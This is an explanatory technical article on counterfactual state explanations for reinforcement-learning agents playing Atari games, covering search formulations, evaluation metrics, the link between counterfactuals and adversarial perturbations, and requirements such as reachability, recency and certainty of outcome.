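# Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement-learning agents: keeping the proposed changes plausible and visible to people

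## What a counterfactual state is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Most current agents use a neural network to decide, and nobody can tell why an agent made a decision by reading the network's parameters. A counterfactual explanation instead presents a slightly altered situation in which the same agent would have acted differently. The alteration points to something that mattered for the original choice.

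Early work on counterfactual explanations dealt with automated decisions about people, such as loan refusals, and their use on reinforcement-learning agents is still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from 2024 or earlier and describes counterfactual explanations as under-represented in the field. It lists five works that produce altered situations and six that produce altered sequences of events.

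### The agent and its environment

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with the Atari game Pacman. The agent steers a figure through a maze, where it collects pills for points and must avoid ghosts. At every step, the agent receives a picture of the game and chooses one of five actions: up, down, left, right or doing nothing. The game then moves on and returns a reward.

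The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the game can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R gives the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The agent chooses actions using a policy, π, which either assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, or gives every action a probability.

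A state can differ from an observation, which is the information the agent receives. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation, and treats them as identical where it sees everything. The difference matters even in Pacman. Huber and colleagues' agents receive the four most recent frames so that they can detect movement, and each frame is shrunk and converted to grey. A person watches a single colour frame, so the team generates one colour frame as the explanation. To check how the agent responds to it, they copy the frame four times and apply the usual conversion. Four identical frames contain no movement, so the agent's input in this check usually differs somewhat from its input during play.

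### From query state to counterfactual state

In the Pacman example, a pill lies in the top right corner of the maze and the agent does not take the fastest path to it. An observer might think that the agent is avoiding a ghost, or that it failed to recognise the shortest path. Huber and colleagues then show the same scene without the ghost. The agent now goes right, straight towards the pill, which supports the explanation that it was avoiding the ghost.

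The terms used here come from Olson and colleagues. The query state s is the state in which someone wants to explain the agent's decision, here the scene with the ghost. The counterfactual action a′ is a different action from the one the agent chose, here moving right. The counterfactual state s′ is a version of s, changed as little as possible, in which the agent's policy selects a′. In their Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the query state, but moves right when a single enemy is missing. The person asking may specify the counterfactual action or accept any action other than the agent's original choice.

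A viewer can draw only limited conclusions from one such pair of pictures. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who introduced this kind of explanation to machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. If the alteration is as small as possible, the decision depended on every feature it changes. But the decision may also depend on features it leaves unchanged. If the maze had contained a second ghost and the explanation had left it in place, the viewer could not have inferred that the agent ignores that ghost.

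### Who wants these explanations

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) distinguishes three audiences for explanations. Developers want to verify a system before they deploy it, and especially to check whether it relies on accidental correlations. Experts who work alongside a system, such as doctors with a diagnostic tool, need reasons to trust or overrule it. People without technical training want to know why the system treated them as it did and what would have changed the result.

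Olson and colleagues describe a more specific use, acceptance testing, in which an end user decides whether to rely on a finished agent. The user watches a replay of the agent, stops at important frames and asks for counterfactual states to judge whether the agent uses the relevant parts of the picture. One agent in their research could not see the laser cannon, which the player controls in Space Invaders. Useful counterfactual states for that agent would repeatedly change enemies and other objects but not the cannon. One such state proves little, for the reason Wachter and colleagues give, but the same omission over many frames is a fair reason to suspect that the agent is not using the cannon in its decisions.

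A loan applicant hopes to follow the explanation as advice, but the tester of a game agent uses the pictures as evidence about the agent. The pictures can serve as evidence only if the tester can see what changed and the altered scene could occur in the game.

### Other things one could alter

Changing the state is one of several ways to ask "what if" about an agent. Another is to keep the state, force a different action and watch what follows. In the Pacman scene, one would send the figure right with the ghost still there and see whether the ghost catches it. Philosophers call the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil, and much work on contrastive explanation in reinforcement learning compares the consequences of the two. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by van der Waa and colleagues that runs the agent's own policy and an alternative policy from the same state for a set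 number of steps and reports the outcomes that only one of them produced. A counterfactual state instead shows the viewer circumstances in which the agent would have chosen the other action.

A third possibility is to alter the agent. In *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to a policy that brings its average return to a specified level, where return is the discounted sum of rewards.

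Gajcin and Dusparic argue that even this range is too narrow, because an agent's behaviour may also depend on its current goal or on how it prioritises several objectives. Their example is an autonomous taxi that takes a passenger on a longer route because it is going to pick up someone else. The most informative counterfactual here changes the taxi's goal rather than the picture of the road. The objection is weaker for games with a single known goal, the setting of most existing work on counterfactual states.

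Saliency maps are more commonly used to explain single decisions by agents that work from images. A saliency map scores each part of the input by its estimated influence on the decision, often by blurring one patch at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changes. In the Pacman scene, it might mark the ghost as important, but it would not show whether the agent would go right if the ghost disappeared, moved away or turned blue.

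### The basic search

The usual mathematical formulation goes back to Wachter and colleagues. Their standard example is an applicant who did not get a loan with an annual income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. To find such an alternative automatically, they take the trained model f, the original input x and the wanted output y′, and search for an altered input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

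The first term is a penalty that is zero if the model gives exactly the wanted output for x′ and grows with the square of the gap. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered input and the original. The weight λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. The same kind of optimiser is used to train networks, but here it adjusts the input while the network's weights stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, keep the best result and suggest offering the others as additional explanations.

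For an agent, f(x′) can be the probability that the policy assigns to the counterfactual action, with a target of 1. Suppose that action is "right" and the search is comparing two altered states. The first is at distance 1 from the query state, and the policy goes right there with probability 0.2. The second is at distance 3, and the probability is 0.9. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.64 and 3.01, so the search selects the first state, even though the agent would probably still not go right. With λ = 10, the totals are 7.4 and 3.1, so it selects the second.

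The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the absolute change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their median), then adding up the results. This is a weighted form of the L1 norm, or Manhattan distance. If half of all applicants have incomes within £10,000 of the median income, a rise of £15,000 adds 1.5 to the distance. A change of a given size adds less to the distance when the feature varies a lot in the data.

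The L1 norm also tends to leave most features untouched. It grows by the same amount with each further unit of change, so the smallest total comes from putting the whole change into the feature that moves the output most. The squared Euclidean distance grows slowly for small changes to a feature and quickly for large ones, which steers the search towards many faint changes. For example, changing one pixel by 100 levels of brightness and changing 100 pixels by one level each both give a plain L1 norm of 100, but the squared Euclidean distance is 10,000 for the first edit and 100 for the second.

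The weighting cannot be applied directly to game images. A pixel in a maze wall has the same value in every frame, so its median absolute deviation is zero, and dividing by it is impossible. Huber and colleagues use the unweighted L1 norm for their images.

### Networks that produce the picture

The search above starts over for every query state and changes the input numbers one by one. Several methods for image-based agents use trained networks instead, and three terms recur in descriptions of these methods.

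A generator is a network that learns to produce new states, here altered versions of a query state. In Huber and colleagues' method, it takes the query state and the counterfactual action as inputs and returns a complete image.

A discriminator is usually a second network that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

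In a latent space, a network represents each input as a fairly short list of numbers instead of many thousands of pixel values. A program can change these numbers slightly and use a generator to turn them back into an image. This may move or remove an entire object, whereas a pixel-by-pixel search would have changed scattered pixels.

### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Three measures appear in most evaluations, and Huber and colleagues give a formula for each. Validity applies to a set of counterfactual states. It is the share for which the agent, on receiving the altered state, really chooses the counterfactual action:

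$$\text{Validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}$$

N is the number of altered states in the test, and N_T is the number that succeed. An altered state that makes the agent go up when the target action was to go right counts as a failure. It would count as a success under the looser definition that Gajcin and Dusparic give for cases without a specified target.

Proximity measures how similar the two images are:

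$$\text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_1}{255 \cdot S}$$

The numerator is the sum of all absolute changes in colour values. S is the number of colour values in the image, which is width times height for a grey image and three times that for a colour image. Each value runs from 0 to 255, so the denominator is the largest possible change, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

Sparsity ignores the size of the changes and counts how many values stayed exactly the same:

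$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_0}{S}$$

The numerator here is the number of values that differ at all. High scores are desirable on all three measures.

Take a grey image of 100 pixels in which five pixels change by 51 levels each. The changes add up to 255, the largest possible total is 25,500, and proximity is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Five of the 100 values differ, which makes sparsity 0.95. Other edits can use up the same total in very different ways:

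| Edit to the 100-pixel image | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel changes by 255 levels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 pixels change by 51 levels each | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 85 pixels change by 3 levels each | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Proximity doesn't distinguish the three edits, even though the first turns a black pixel white and the last would be hard to notice. Proximity also varied little in tests by Huber and colleagues. Across all the agents and both methods, average proximity stayed between 0.992 and 0.998, while average sparsity ranged from 0.32 to 0.97. A high proximity score on a game image is therefore not very informative unless sparsity is reported with it.

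Readers who compare papers need to check whether a higher or lower sparsity score is better. Some papers count the features that changed, as does a method by Dandl and colleagues that Gajcin and Dusparic review. Others report that count as a share of all features, so the five-pixel edit scores 0.05, and lower is better.

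## How an unconstrained search goes wrong

The basic search looks for the nearest input on which the agent chooses the counterfactual action. Its formula doesn't account for whether a person can see the change or whether the game could produce the resulting input. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) warns that methods that directly alter an input image produce either incongruous pictures or adversarial ones, in which the edit changes the network's output but is usually too faint for people to notice.

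An unconstrained search can produce a counterfactual state that is implausible, meaning the environment could not produce it, or an edit that is imperceptible, meaning a person comparing the two states cannot see what changed. These failures are separate. For example, a maze with two Pacmans is obviously altered but impossible in the game, while a maze in which every pixel is very slightly brighter would pass for the original.

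### Changes too faint to see

The agent in this example reads four grey frames of 80 by 80 pixels, the same input size as the Atari agents that Olson and colleagues trained. That makes 25,600 inputs, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Real agents pass these numbers through several layers, but this one only multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The sum is the margin by which the agent prefers going left over going right. In the query state the margin is 2, so the agent goes left.

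Now lower every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and raise every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes 0.01ε off the margin, and together they take off

$$25{,}600 \times 0.01 \times \varepsilon = 256\,\varepsilon$$

The preference disappears when 256ε = 2, at ε ≈ 0.0078, which is about two grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The calculation assumes that every pixel can change by ε in the required direction. A black pixel cannot get darker, so a real search would have to change the other pixels a little more.

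The edit works because the agent has so many inputs. An agent with only 100 inputs and weights of the same size would need ε = 2, which is twice the distance from black to white. The directions of the changes matter too. Moving each of the 25,600 inputs up or down by 0.0078 at random would typically change the margin by only about 0.0125, because most of the effects would cancel out. An agent can therefore cope well with random noise and still switch its action after an equally faint edit computed by an optimiser.

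The choice of distance does not necessarily prevent this. Moving 200 inputs all the way from black to white or back would also remove the margin, and a person would see the change. Both edits have an L1 norm of 200, and the faint one again has the smaller squared Euclidean distance. In a real network, where some inputs have more influence than others, minimising the L1 norm would concentrate the change in the few most influential inputs, but these need not form an object that a person would recognise.

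The usual scores do not reliably expose such edits either. On a grey image of 100 pixels, changing every pixel by two levels adds up to 200 levels out of a possible 25,500, which gives a proximity of 0.992. The visible edit from the previous section, five pixels by 51 levels each, scores 0.99. Proximity thus ranks the invisible edit higher, and 0.992 is also within the range of averages that Huber and colleagues report for working methods. Sparsity does separate the two edits, scoring the faint one 0 and the visible one 0.95. But changing a single pixel by two levels gives a sparsity of 0.99, and nobody would see that either. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a search that follows the gradient in the input may shift a minimal set of pixels, which users may not perceive and which tells them little about the model.

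A meaningful change can also be too small to see. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and fires torpedoes at enemies, but only one torpedo can be on the screen at a time. In one counterfactual state by Olson and colleagues, the agent moves without shooting, partly because a torpedo is already on the screen. The team marks altered regions in red, but admits that the mark on the torpedo is imperceptible at the published image size.

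### The same edits as attacks

Neural-network security researchers knew about such edits before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that alters a network's output and that people usually cannot notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Early work dealt with image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) then attacked trained Atari agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*.

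Their main tool, the fast gradient sign method, computes the perturbation η in one step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

θ is the network's weights, x is the input and y is the policy's weighting of the actions. J is a loss that grows as the policy puts less weight on the action it currently rates highest. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input, the rate at which J changes as that input rises slightly. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear agent, this produces exactly the edit worked out above. Deep networks are not linear, but Huang and colleagues point out that they often learn functions made of large linear pieces, so the shortcut works on them too.

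The team attacked agents for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, trained with three different learning algorithms. In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, reduced the agent's score by half or more. When the altered frame is saved as an ordinary 8-bit image, rounding removes the perturbation and the frame is identical to the original. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) maps single decisions, showing the action that a policy most often chooses at points around a given input. In these maps, too, small changes to the input could drastically change the action.

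These experiments are old and used small networks, but the main studies of counterfactual states use the same kinds of agent, often on the same games. Huang and colleagues aimed to push agents away from their current action and measured the points they lost over whole games, whereas a counterfactual search aims to steer an agent towards a chosen action in one state. The mathematics is similar enough that a search with no further constraints can produce an attack.

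### Is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

When Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations, they called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They still saw two differences. Work on adversarial attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many variables, and the altered images fell outside the space of real images, so they did not describe a possible world.

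In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both points. Su and colleagues had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, an edit that is sparse and visible but explains nothing. Others had printed adversarial images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the photographs still fooled the classifier, so it is hard to call such images impossible. Browne and Swift conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent and differ in what their inputs mean. A loan applicant understands a change in income, but a change in one pixel has no meaning of its own, so the same computation on pixels gives no explanation.

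Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) support the mathematical half of this claim in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the methods' solutions and check these bounds on several real data sets. These results don't settle whether a given solution explains anything.

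In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different things, even though the same method can find both. He imagines a classifier that is right about every image that has a correct label. The search would still find counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but it could not find adversarial examples, because the classifier never errs. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be.

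He also says that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different output, whereas an adversarial example only needs to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. Any unnecessary change makes a counterfactual misleading. If a higher income alone would have got a refused applicant accepted, a slightly more distant counterfactual that also changed the applicant's gender would present gender as a cause, although it made no difference.

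Freiesleben also explains why searches on images often end in misclassified inputs. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with a different output is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for such inputs is unreliable.

A more suitable distance measure may not solve the problem. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so they would also be close under a measure that matched human judgement. Freiesleben suspects that part of the cause is that the network has not learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart, but he leaves the question to experiment.

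Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification is hard to apply to agents because it requires a correct answer. Reinforcement-learning agents do not learn from a list of correct actions, as Huber and colleagues note, and several actions may be equally good in a given state. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the action the policy rates highest is the best one. Suppose Pacman stands in an empty corridor where left and right are equally good, and a faint edit makes the agent turn round. The agent has made no mistake, so the edited state is not adversarial in Freiesleben's sense, but it is useless as an explanation because the viewer sees the same picture twice. A clear and possible scene in which the agent runs into a ghost does involve a mistake, and a tester would very much want to see it. Perceptibility and plausibility are therefore more useful criteria than misclassification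 for judging explanations.

An imperceptible counterfactual does correctly show that the policy is fragile at this state, because someone who controls the input could switch the action without anyone noticing. This fragility matters for security. For example, Huang and colleagues mention that carefully placed paint on a road could confuse a car's lane-following policy.

A faint perturbation does not show which object mattered. In the linear example, every pixel contributes the same tiny share of the change, whether it belongs to a ghost, a wall or an empty corridor. The viewer cannot conclude that the ghost was irrelevant either, since removing it might also have made the agent go right. The perturbation may also disturb other agents, in which case a tester learns little from it about how the agents differ. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one policy also harmed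 other policies trained on the same game, though usually less. In most games, this held even when the policies were trained with different learning algorithms.

### States the game never produces

One can force the search to make visible changes. Huang and colleagues tried a variant that puts the same total change into a few influential pixels instead of spreading it over all of them. With ε = 0.001 and an input of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, that total can turn about 28 inputs from black to white. These attacks did the most damage of the three types they compared. In Pong, the best perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. This edit shows a viewer that the agent responds to a ball-like patch. But Pong has only one ball, so the picture doesn't show what a counterfactual state should, which is what the agent would do if the real ball were lower.

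Olson and colleagues met both failures when they looked for a method to compare with their own. They tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, which Dhurandhar and colleagues developed for classifiers in 2018. Among other things, it searches for "pertinent negatives", features that are absent from an input and would change the decision if present. Olson and colleagues used the pixels of Atari frames as features and treated the results as counterfactual states. They searched extensively over the method's settings, but the resulting frames were all either identical to the query state or marred by obvious "snow", specks scattered over the picture. They attribute this to the large number of pixels, and they left the method out of their user study.

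The trial is informal evidence, since it covers one method on one type of input and better settings may exist, but it shows how narrow the useful range of penalties can be. A strong penalty on distance leaves the frame as it was, while a weaker one lets the optimiser alter unrelated pixels. If a frame looks unchanged, the search may have made no edit, or one too faint to see. Giving the frame to the agent and checking its action can distinguish the two cases.

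Snow is easy to recognise as an error, but the generator that Olson and colleagues built produced a less obvious one in Seaquest. One of its counterfactual states contains two submarines, although no training frame had more than one. Each submarine looks right and is in a plausible position, but the rules of the game don't allow two at once.

Methods that assemble pictures from realistic parts have the same weakness. Some explain image classifiers by swapping regions between two photographs, and others by filling a region with generated content. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) argues that such replacements easily violate the rules that Atari frames obey. Similarly, a chess position can contain only ordinary pieces on ordinary squares and still be impossible to reach in a game.

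An impossible state is poor evidence about the agent, even if the agent does choose the counterfactual action in it. An agent that has only controlled one submarine has never had to learn what to do with two, so its response may have little to do with how it plays the actual game. The viewer also can't tell whether the agent reacted to the old submarine, the new one or both. Yeh and colleagues note that users may discount examples that seem implausible.

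Some flaws are less harmful than others. Another frame by Olson and colleagues, from the game Q\*bert, shows the player's figure higher up on a pyramid of cubes. The figure is drawn imperfectly, but they consider it good enough to convey why the agent would jump down and left. Although the figure is blurred, the frame still shows a situation that can arise in the game.

### Why a high probability detects neither failure

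Olson and colleagues call it misleading to judge a counterfactual state by the probability that the policy assigns to the counterfactual action. They note that this probability can be high both for frames that people immediately recognise as fake and for adversarial examples with imperceptible changes.

The linear agent shows why it fails for faint edits. Many policies convert the scores of the actions into probabilities with a function called softmax. For two actions and a margin m in favour of left, the probability of going right is

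$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

In the query state m is 2, so the agent goes right with a probability of only 12%. The following table gives the results of shifting every input by a few grey levels in the direction that favours right:

| Shift per input, in grey levels | Margin for left | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 12% |
| 2 | −0.01 | 50% |
| 4 | −2.02 | 88% |
| 8 | −6.03 | 99.8% |

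Even the last shift is only 3% of the range from black to white. A tester who requires a probability above 99% would therefore get a slightly stronger version of the same faint pattern and learn nothing more about the ghost or the pill. The table also shows that a confident decision can be fragile, since the agent went left with a probability of 88% and a shift of two to four grey levels was enough to reverse that.

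The policy cannot flag an impossible frame because its only outputs are the probabilities of the available actions, which always add up to 1. A frame full of snow or a sea with two submarines receives a set of probabilities like any other input, and one of them may well be close to 1. Checking validity doesn't detect these frames either, since validity depends only on the action chosen.

### What the agent reads and what a person sees

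An Atari agent's input differs from the picture on the screen in size, colour and number of frames, although we have treated the two as the same so far. Each difference can hide an edit from the person or from the agent.

The number of frames that the search may alter matters most. If it may alter all four frames that the agent reads, it can put the whole change into the three earlier ones, which the person does not see. In the linear example, those three frames hold 19,200 inputs, and a shift of less than three grey levels in each input would remove the margin. The picture shown to the person would then be identical to the query state. Larger edits could also go unseen. For example, changing a ghost's position in the earlier frames makes it seem to move in a different direction, but the current frame does not show this.

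A colour change can instead be hidden from the agent if its input is converted to greyscale. The standard conversion turns both a pure red of 255 and a green of about 130 into grey level 76. If an edit turned a red ghost that green, a person would notice at once, but the agent's input would stay the same. Shrinking the frame can similarly weaken or remove thin objects that are clear on the full-size screen.

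Tests of validity should therefore start from the picture the person will see. The tester saves that picture, reloads it, converts it the way game frames are converted and gives it to the agent. If a perturbation vanishes in an 8-bit image, the agent returns to its original action and the test catches the failure. Huber and colleagues' check starts from the colour frame in this way, but Samadi and colleagues object that the agent's response to four copies of one frame can mislabel the state. Their own generator produces four grey frames for the agent, one for each time step, and a colour frame for the viewer. Validity then refers to an input that includes movement, but the viewer has to trust that the colour frame shows what changed in the grey ones. A tester can check this for the current time step by converting the colour frame to grey and comparing it with the agent's frame. The three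 earlier steps have no colour frame, so the tester has to inspect their grey frames directly.

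## Deciding which changes to allow

A search avoids faint and impossible changes only if someone specifies which changes to allow. Most work on agents has borrowed its criteria from research on classifiers. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the borrowed definitions do not fit tasks that unfold over time. In her doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) replaces them with five requirements for agents.

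### Why the criteria for classifiers do not fit

Classifiers usually learn from independent labelled examples (supervised learning), so two inputs count as close if their features are similar. An agent's states follow from one another, and two states with nearly the same features can be many actions apart. In Gajcin's example, a farmer asks an advisory system why it predicts a low yield for a tomato plant. A field of beans is very close by features, because only the crop differs. But the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season, whereas giving the tomatoes more water yesterday would change a much more recent decision.

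How close a counterfactual is also depends on chance. A refused loan applicant could get a higher income through a single action, buying a lottery ticket, but would probably have to buy a great many tickets before winning. Counting changed features or actions doesn't account for this.

The third difference is that agents don't come with a training set. Researchers treat a classifier's training set as a sample of realistic inputs. In the AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin names the lack of such a set as one of the main obstacles for agents.

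Deciding which changes to allow is in one respect easier for agents than for classifiers. Someone explaining a classifier must know how its features depend on each other. Otherwise the search may propose that an applicant get a master's degree without getting any older, and the error will not be detectable from the data, because other people of that age have the degree. In an environment, executing an action also changes the features that depend on it. The environment also fixes some features that no developer would think to list, such as the position of the goal in a maze.

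Gajcin's five requirements are validity, reachability, recency, plausibility and certainty of outcome. They don't cover whether a person can see the change, so a user has to add perceptibility. She also uses "plausibility" more narrowly than usual, for states the agent's own policy would be likely to reach. Her measure of this is called fidelity, and using that name for the property avoids confusion.

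### Tests on the altered state

The direct test of perceptibility is to show people both pictures and count how many point to the altered place. For thousands of candidates, a program can apply a faster rule. It could mark every pixel that differs by at least 20 grey levels and accept the candidate only if the marks include a connected patch of at least 12 pixels. This would reject faint edits and scattered noise. Both thresholds are guesses until a test with viewers confirms them. A state can fail on perceptibility alone. For example, the next frame in Space Invaders might differ only by an enemy's shot being one pixel lower. The agent can reach that frame with certainty in one action, but hardly anyone would spot the difference.

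Likeness to recorded states is usually a distance. Dandl and colleagues, whose method for classifiers Gajcin summarises, measure how far the altered input is from the nearest recorded one:

$$\min_{r \in R}\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta(s'_j,\,r_j)$$

R is the set of recorded states and p is the number of features. For a numerical feature, δ is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, δ is 0 if the values match and 1 otherwise. Other methods require the changed input to have a minimum probability under a model of the data, or require a chain of similar examples between the original and changed inputs. Some measure how poorly a trained network reconstructs the state. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that researchers have no common understanding of what makes an input realistic.

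A state can be close to a recorded state and still be impossible. For example, a chess position can be represented as 64 squares, each empty or holding a certain piece. Removing a king from a recorded position changes one square, so the resulting position is at most 1/64, or about 0.016, from the nearest recorded one. An ordinary move without a capture changes two squares, so if the new position is not in the record, its distance can be 0.031, a worse score than that of the impossible board without a king.

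The opposite error also occurs. Gajcin describes a farming agent whose policy is to avoid pesticides. A freshly sprayed field may be one action away and satisfy every rule, but nothing like it appears in recordings of this agent.

Enforcing the environment's rules requires a list of yes-or-no checks, such as one king per side, one submarine, at most one torpedo, and the goal in its usual place. The state must pass all of them. These checks may be the only test that the Seaquest frame with two submarines fails. The list catches only the violations its author thought of, and on images a program first has to find and count the objects. The list can also rule out a familiar explanation, such as removing a ghost in Pacman. If a version of the game always has the same number of ghosts on the screen, removing one breaks a rule, and the search would have to move the ghost to a distant corridor instead.

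*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for agents as limited so far to simplified environments like gridworlds and Atari games. Gajcin also tested hers on simulated farming, highway driving and bike sharing, so that description is slightly too narrow. But these are all simulators with known rules, and nobody could list the rules of a real road as completely.

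### The chess position that no play can reach

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate reachability by asking of a chess program, "In what position would c4c8 be the best move?", where c4c8 means moving the piece on square c4 to c8. They answer it with FACE, a method for classifiers. FACE treats each example in a data set as a point in a network and links points that have many other examples between them. It then follows the shortest path from the original to an example with the desired output.

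The resulting position looks much like the original and can satisfy validity, sparsity and closeness to the data all at once. But no sequence of legal moves leads to it from the original, so Gajcin and Dusparic consider it useless as advice to a player.

Such a position may still be possible. FACE picks its answer from the data set, so if the set holds only positions from real games, this one occurred in a real game. It is unreachable from the query state because some changes in chess are permanent. Pawns never move backwards, and captured pieces do not return. If a white pawn stands on e4, no continuation of the game puts it back on e2, although every standard game begins with a pawn there. Likewise, pills that Pacman has eaten do not return on the current level, and a farmer cannot undo planting a crop. A state can also be unreachable because it belongs to another episode, for example one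 with a different maze.

Gajcin's thesis also mentions a chess position without kings, which would never occur in the agent's experience. This defect is more serious because such a board is poor evidence about how the program plays. The unreachable position from another game may still be perfectly good evidence, and is unhelpful only to someone who wants to know how to get there.

### Tests on the path

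Reachability, recency and certainty cannot be read off the altered state. They depend on a starting state x\*, a sequence of actions A and the chance events w that occur along the way. A state s′ is reachable within k steps if some A of at most k actions and some possible w satisfy

$$\text{execute}(x^*, A, w) = s'$$

A path that ends in s′ proves that the state is reachable. A failed search proves little unless it was exhaustive, and exhaustive searches quickly become too large to run. With Pacman's five actions and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, action sequences to try, even without counting random outcomes. Checking a rule such as the one about pawns can be a much faster way to determine whether a state is reachable. Gajcin's own search method, RACCER, doesn't need a separate reachability test because it considers only states that it reaches by running actions in the environment.

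Recency requires a short path, which Gajcin measures by temporal distance. This is the number of actions in A if the alternative starts from the query state, or the number of actions from the first departure onwards if it starts in the past. Suppose the agent went up, up, left, left, down, and the alternative is up, up, right, left, down. The sequences differ in one action, but the temporal distance is 3 because every action from the departure onwards counts. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes other work that limits the number of diverging actions, which would be 1 here. The farmer could have planted the field of beans, and it may well appear in the records, but it fails on recency because it departs from the actual season in the first week. Gajcin supports the recency requirement with psychological research, which found that people tend to explain an outcome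 by imagining changes to the most recent events.

Gajcin also accepts alternatives in which the agent acted identically and only the weather differed. The formula assigns these no distance because they contain no differing action. A user who allows them should count from the first step at which either the actions or the chance events differ.

Certainty of outcome is the probability that the path leads to a state in which the agent chooses the counterfactual action a′:

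$$St = P\bigl[\pi(x') = a' \,\bigm|\, x' = \text{execute}(x^*, A, w)\bigr]$$

One can estimate the probability of success by running the same actions many times and counting the successes. If 90 of 100 runs succeed, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points. The lottery ticket is reachable and recent but fails this test.

The state shown can be atypical even when its certainty score is high. Gajcin describes a treatment that leads to moderate recovery in 99% of cases and full recovery in 1%, and she warns that showing the full recovery would mislead people about the treatment. Suppose the counterfactual action a′ is to discharge the patient, and the agent would do so after either kind of recovery. The formula then gives both recoveries a certainty of 100%, because it counts every state in which the agent chooses a′. The user also needs to know the share of runs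 that end in a state like the one shown.

Fidelity asks how likely the agent itself would be to take the path. The pesticide path fails, and Gajcin would rather show the farmer a field with more water. Her thesis defines fidelity as the average probability that the policy assigns to the actions on the path. Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a study of altered states in which the outcome stays the same, multiply the probabilities instead and subtract the product from 1. The choice matters:

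| Probabilities of the three actions | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

A path can have a high average action probability even if it includes a step the agent would almost never take. The product of the probabilities is low for such a path, but it also shrinks with every additional action, so it penalises long paths a second time if the user already measures recency.

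Strict fidelity to the agent's policy can leave no counterfactuals to show. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the agent's own actions lead from the query state only to states it is about to visit anyway, and from an earlier state back to the query state. For deterministic policies, Gajcin suggests scoring each action by the return the agent expects from it, so that a good second choice still counts as plausible.

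### Three different questions

Which of these tests to impose depends on what the user wants to know:

| Question | Where the alternative starts | Tests that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| What would have had to be different in the past? | A state some steps before the query state | Reachability from that earlier state, recency, certainty |
| What could change from here? | The query state | Reachability from the query state, recency, certainty |
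| What does the agent respond to at all? | Nowhere in particular | Perceptibility, the environment's rules |

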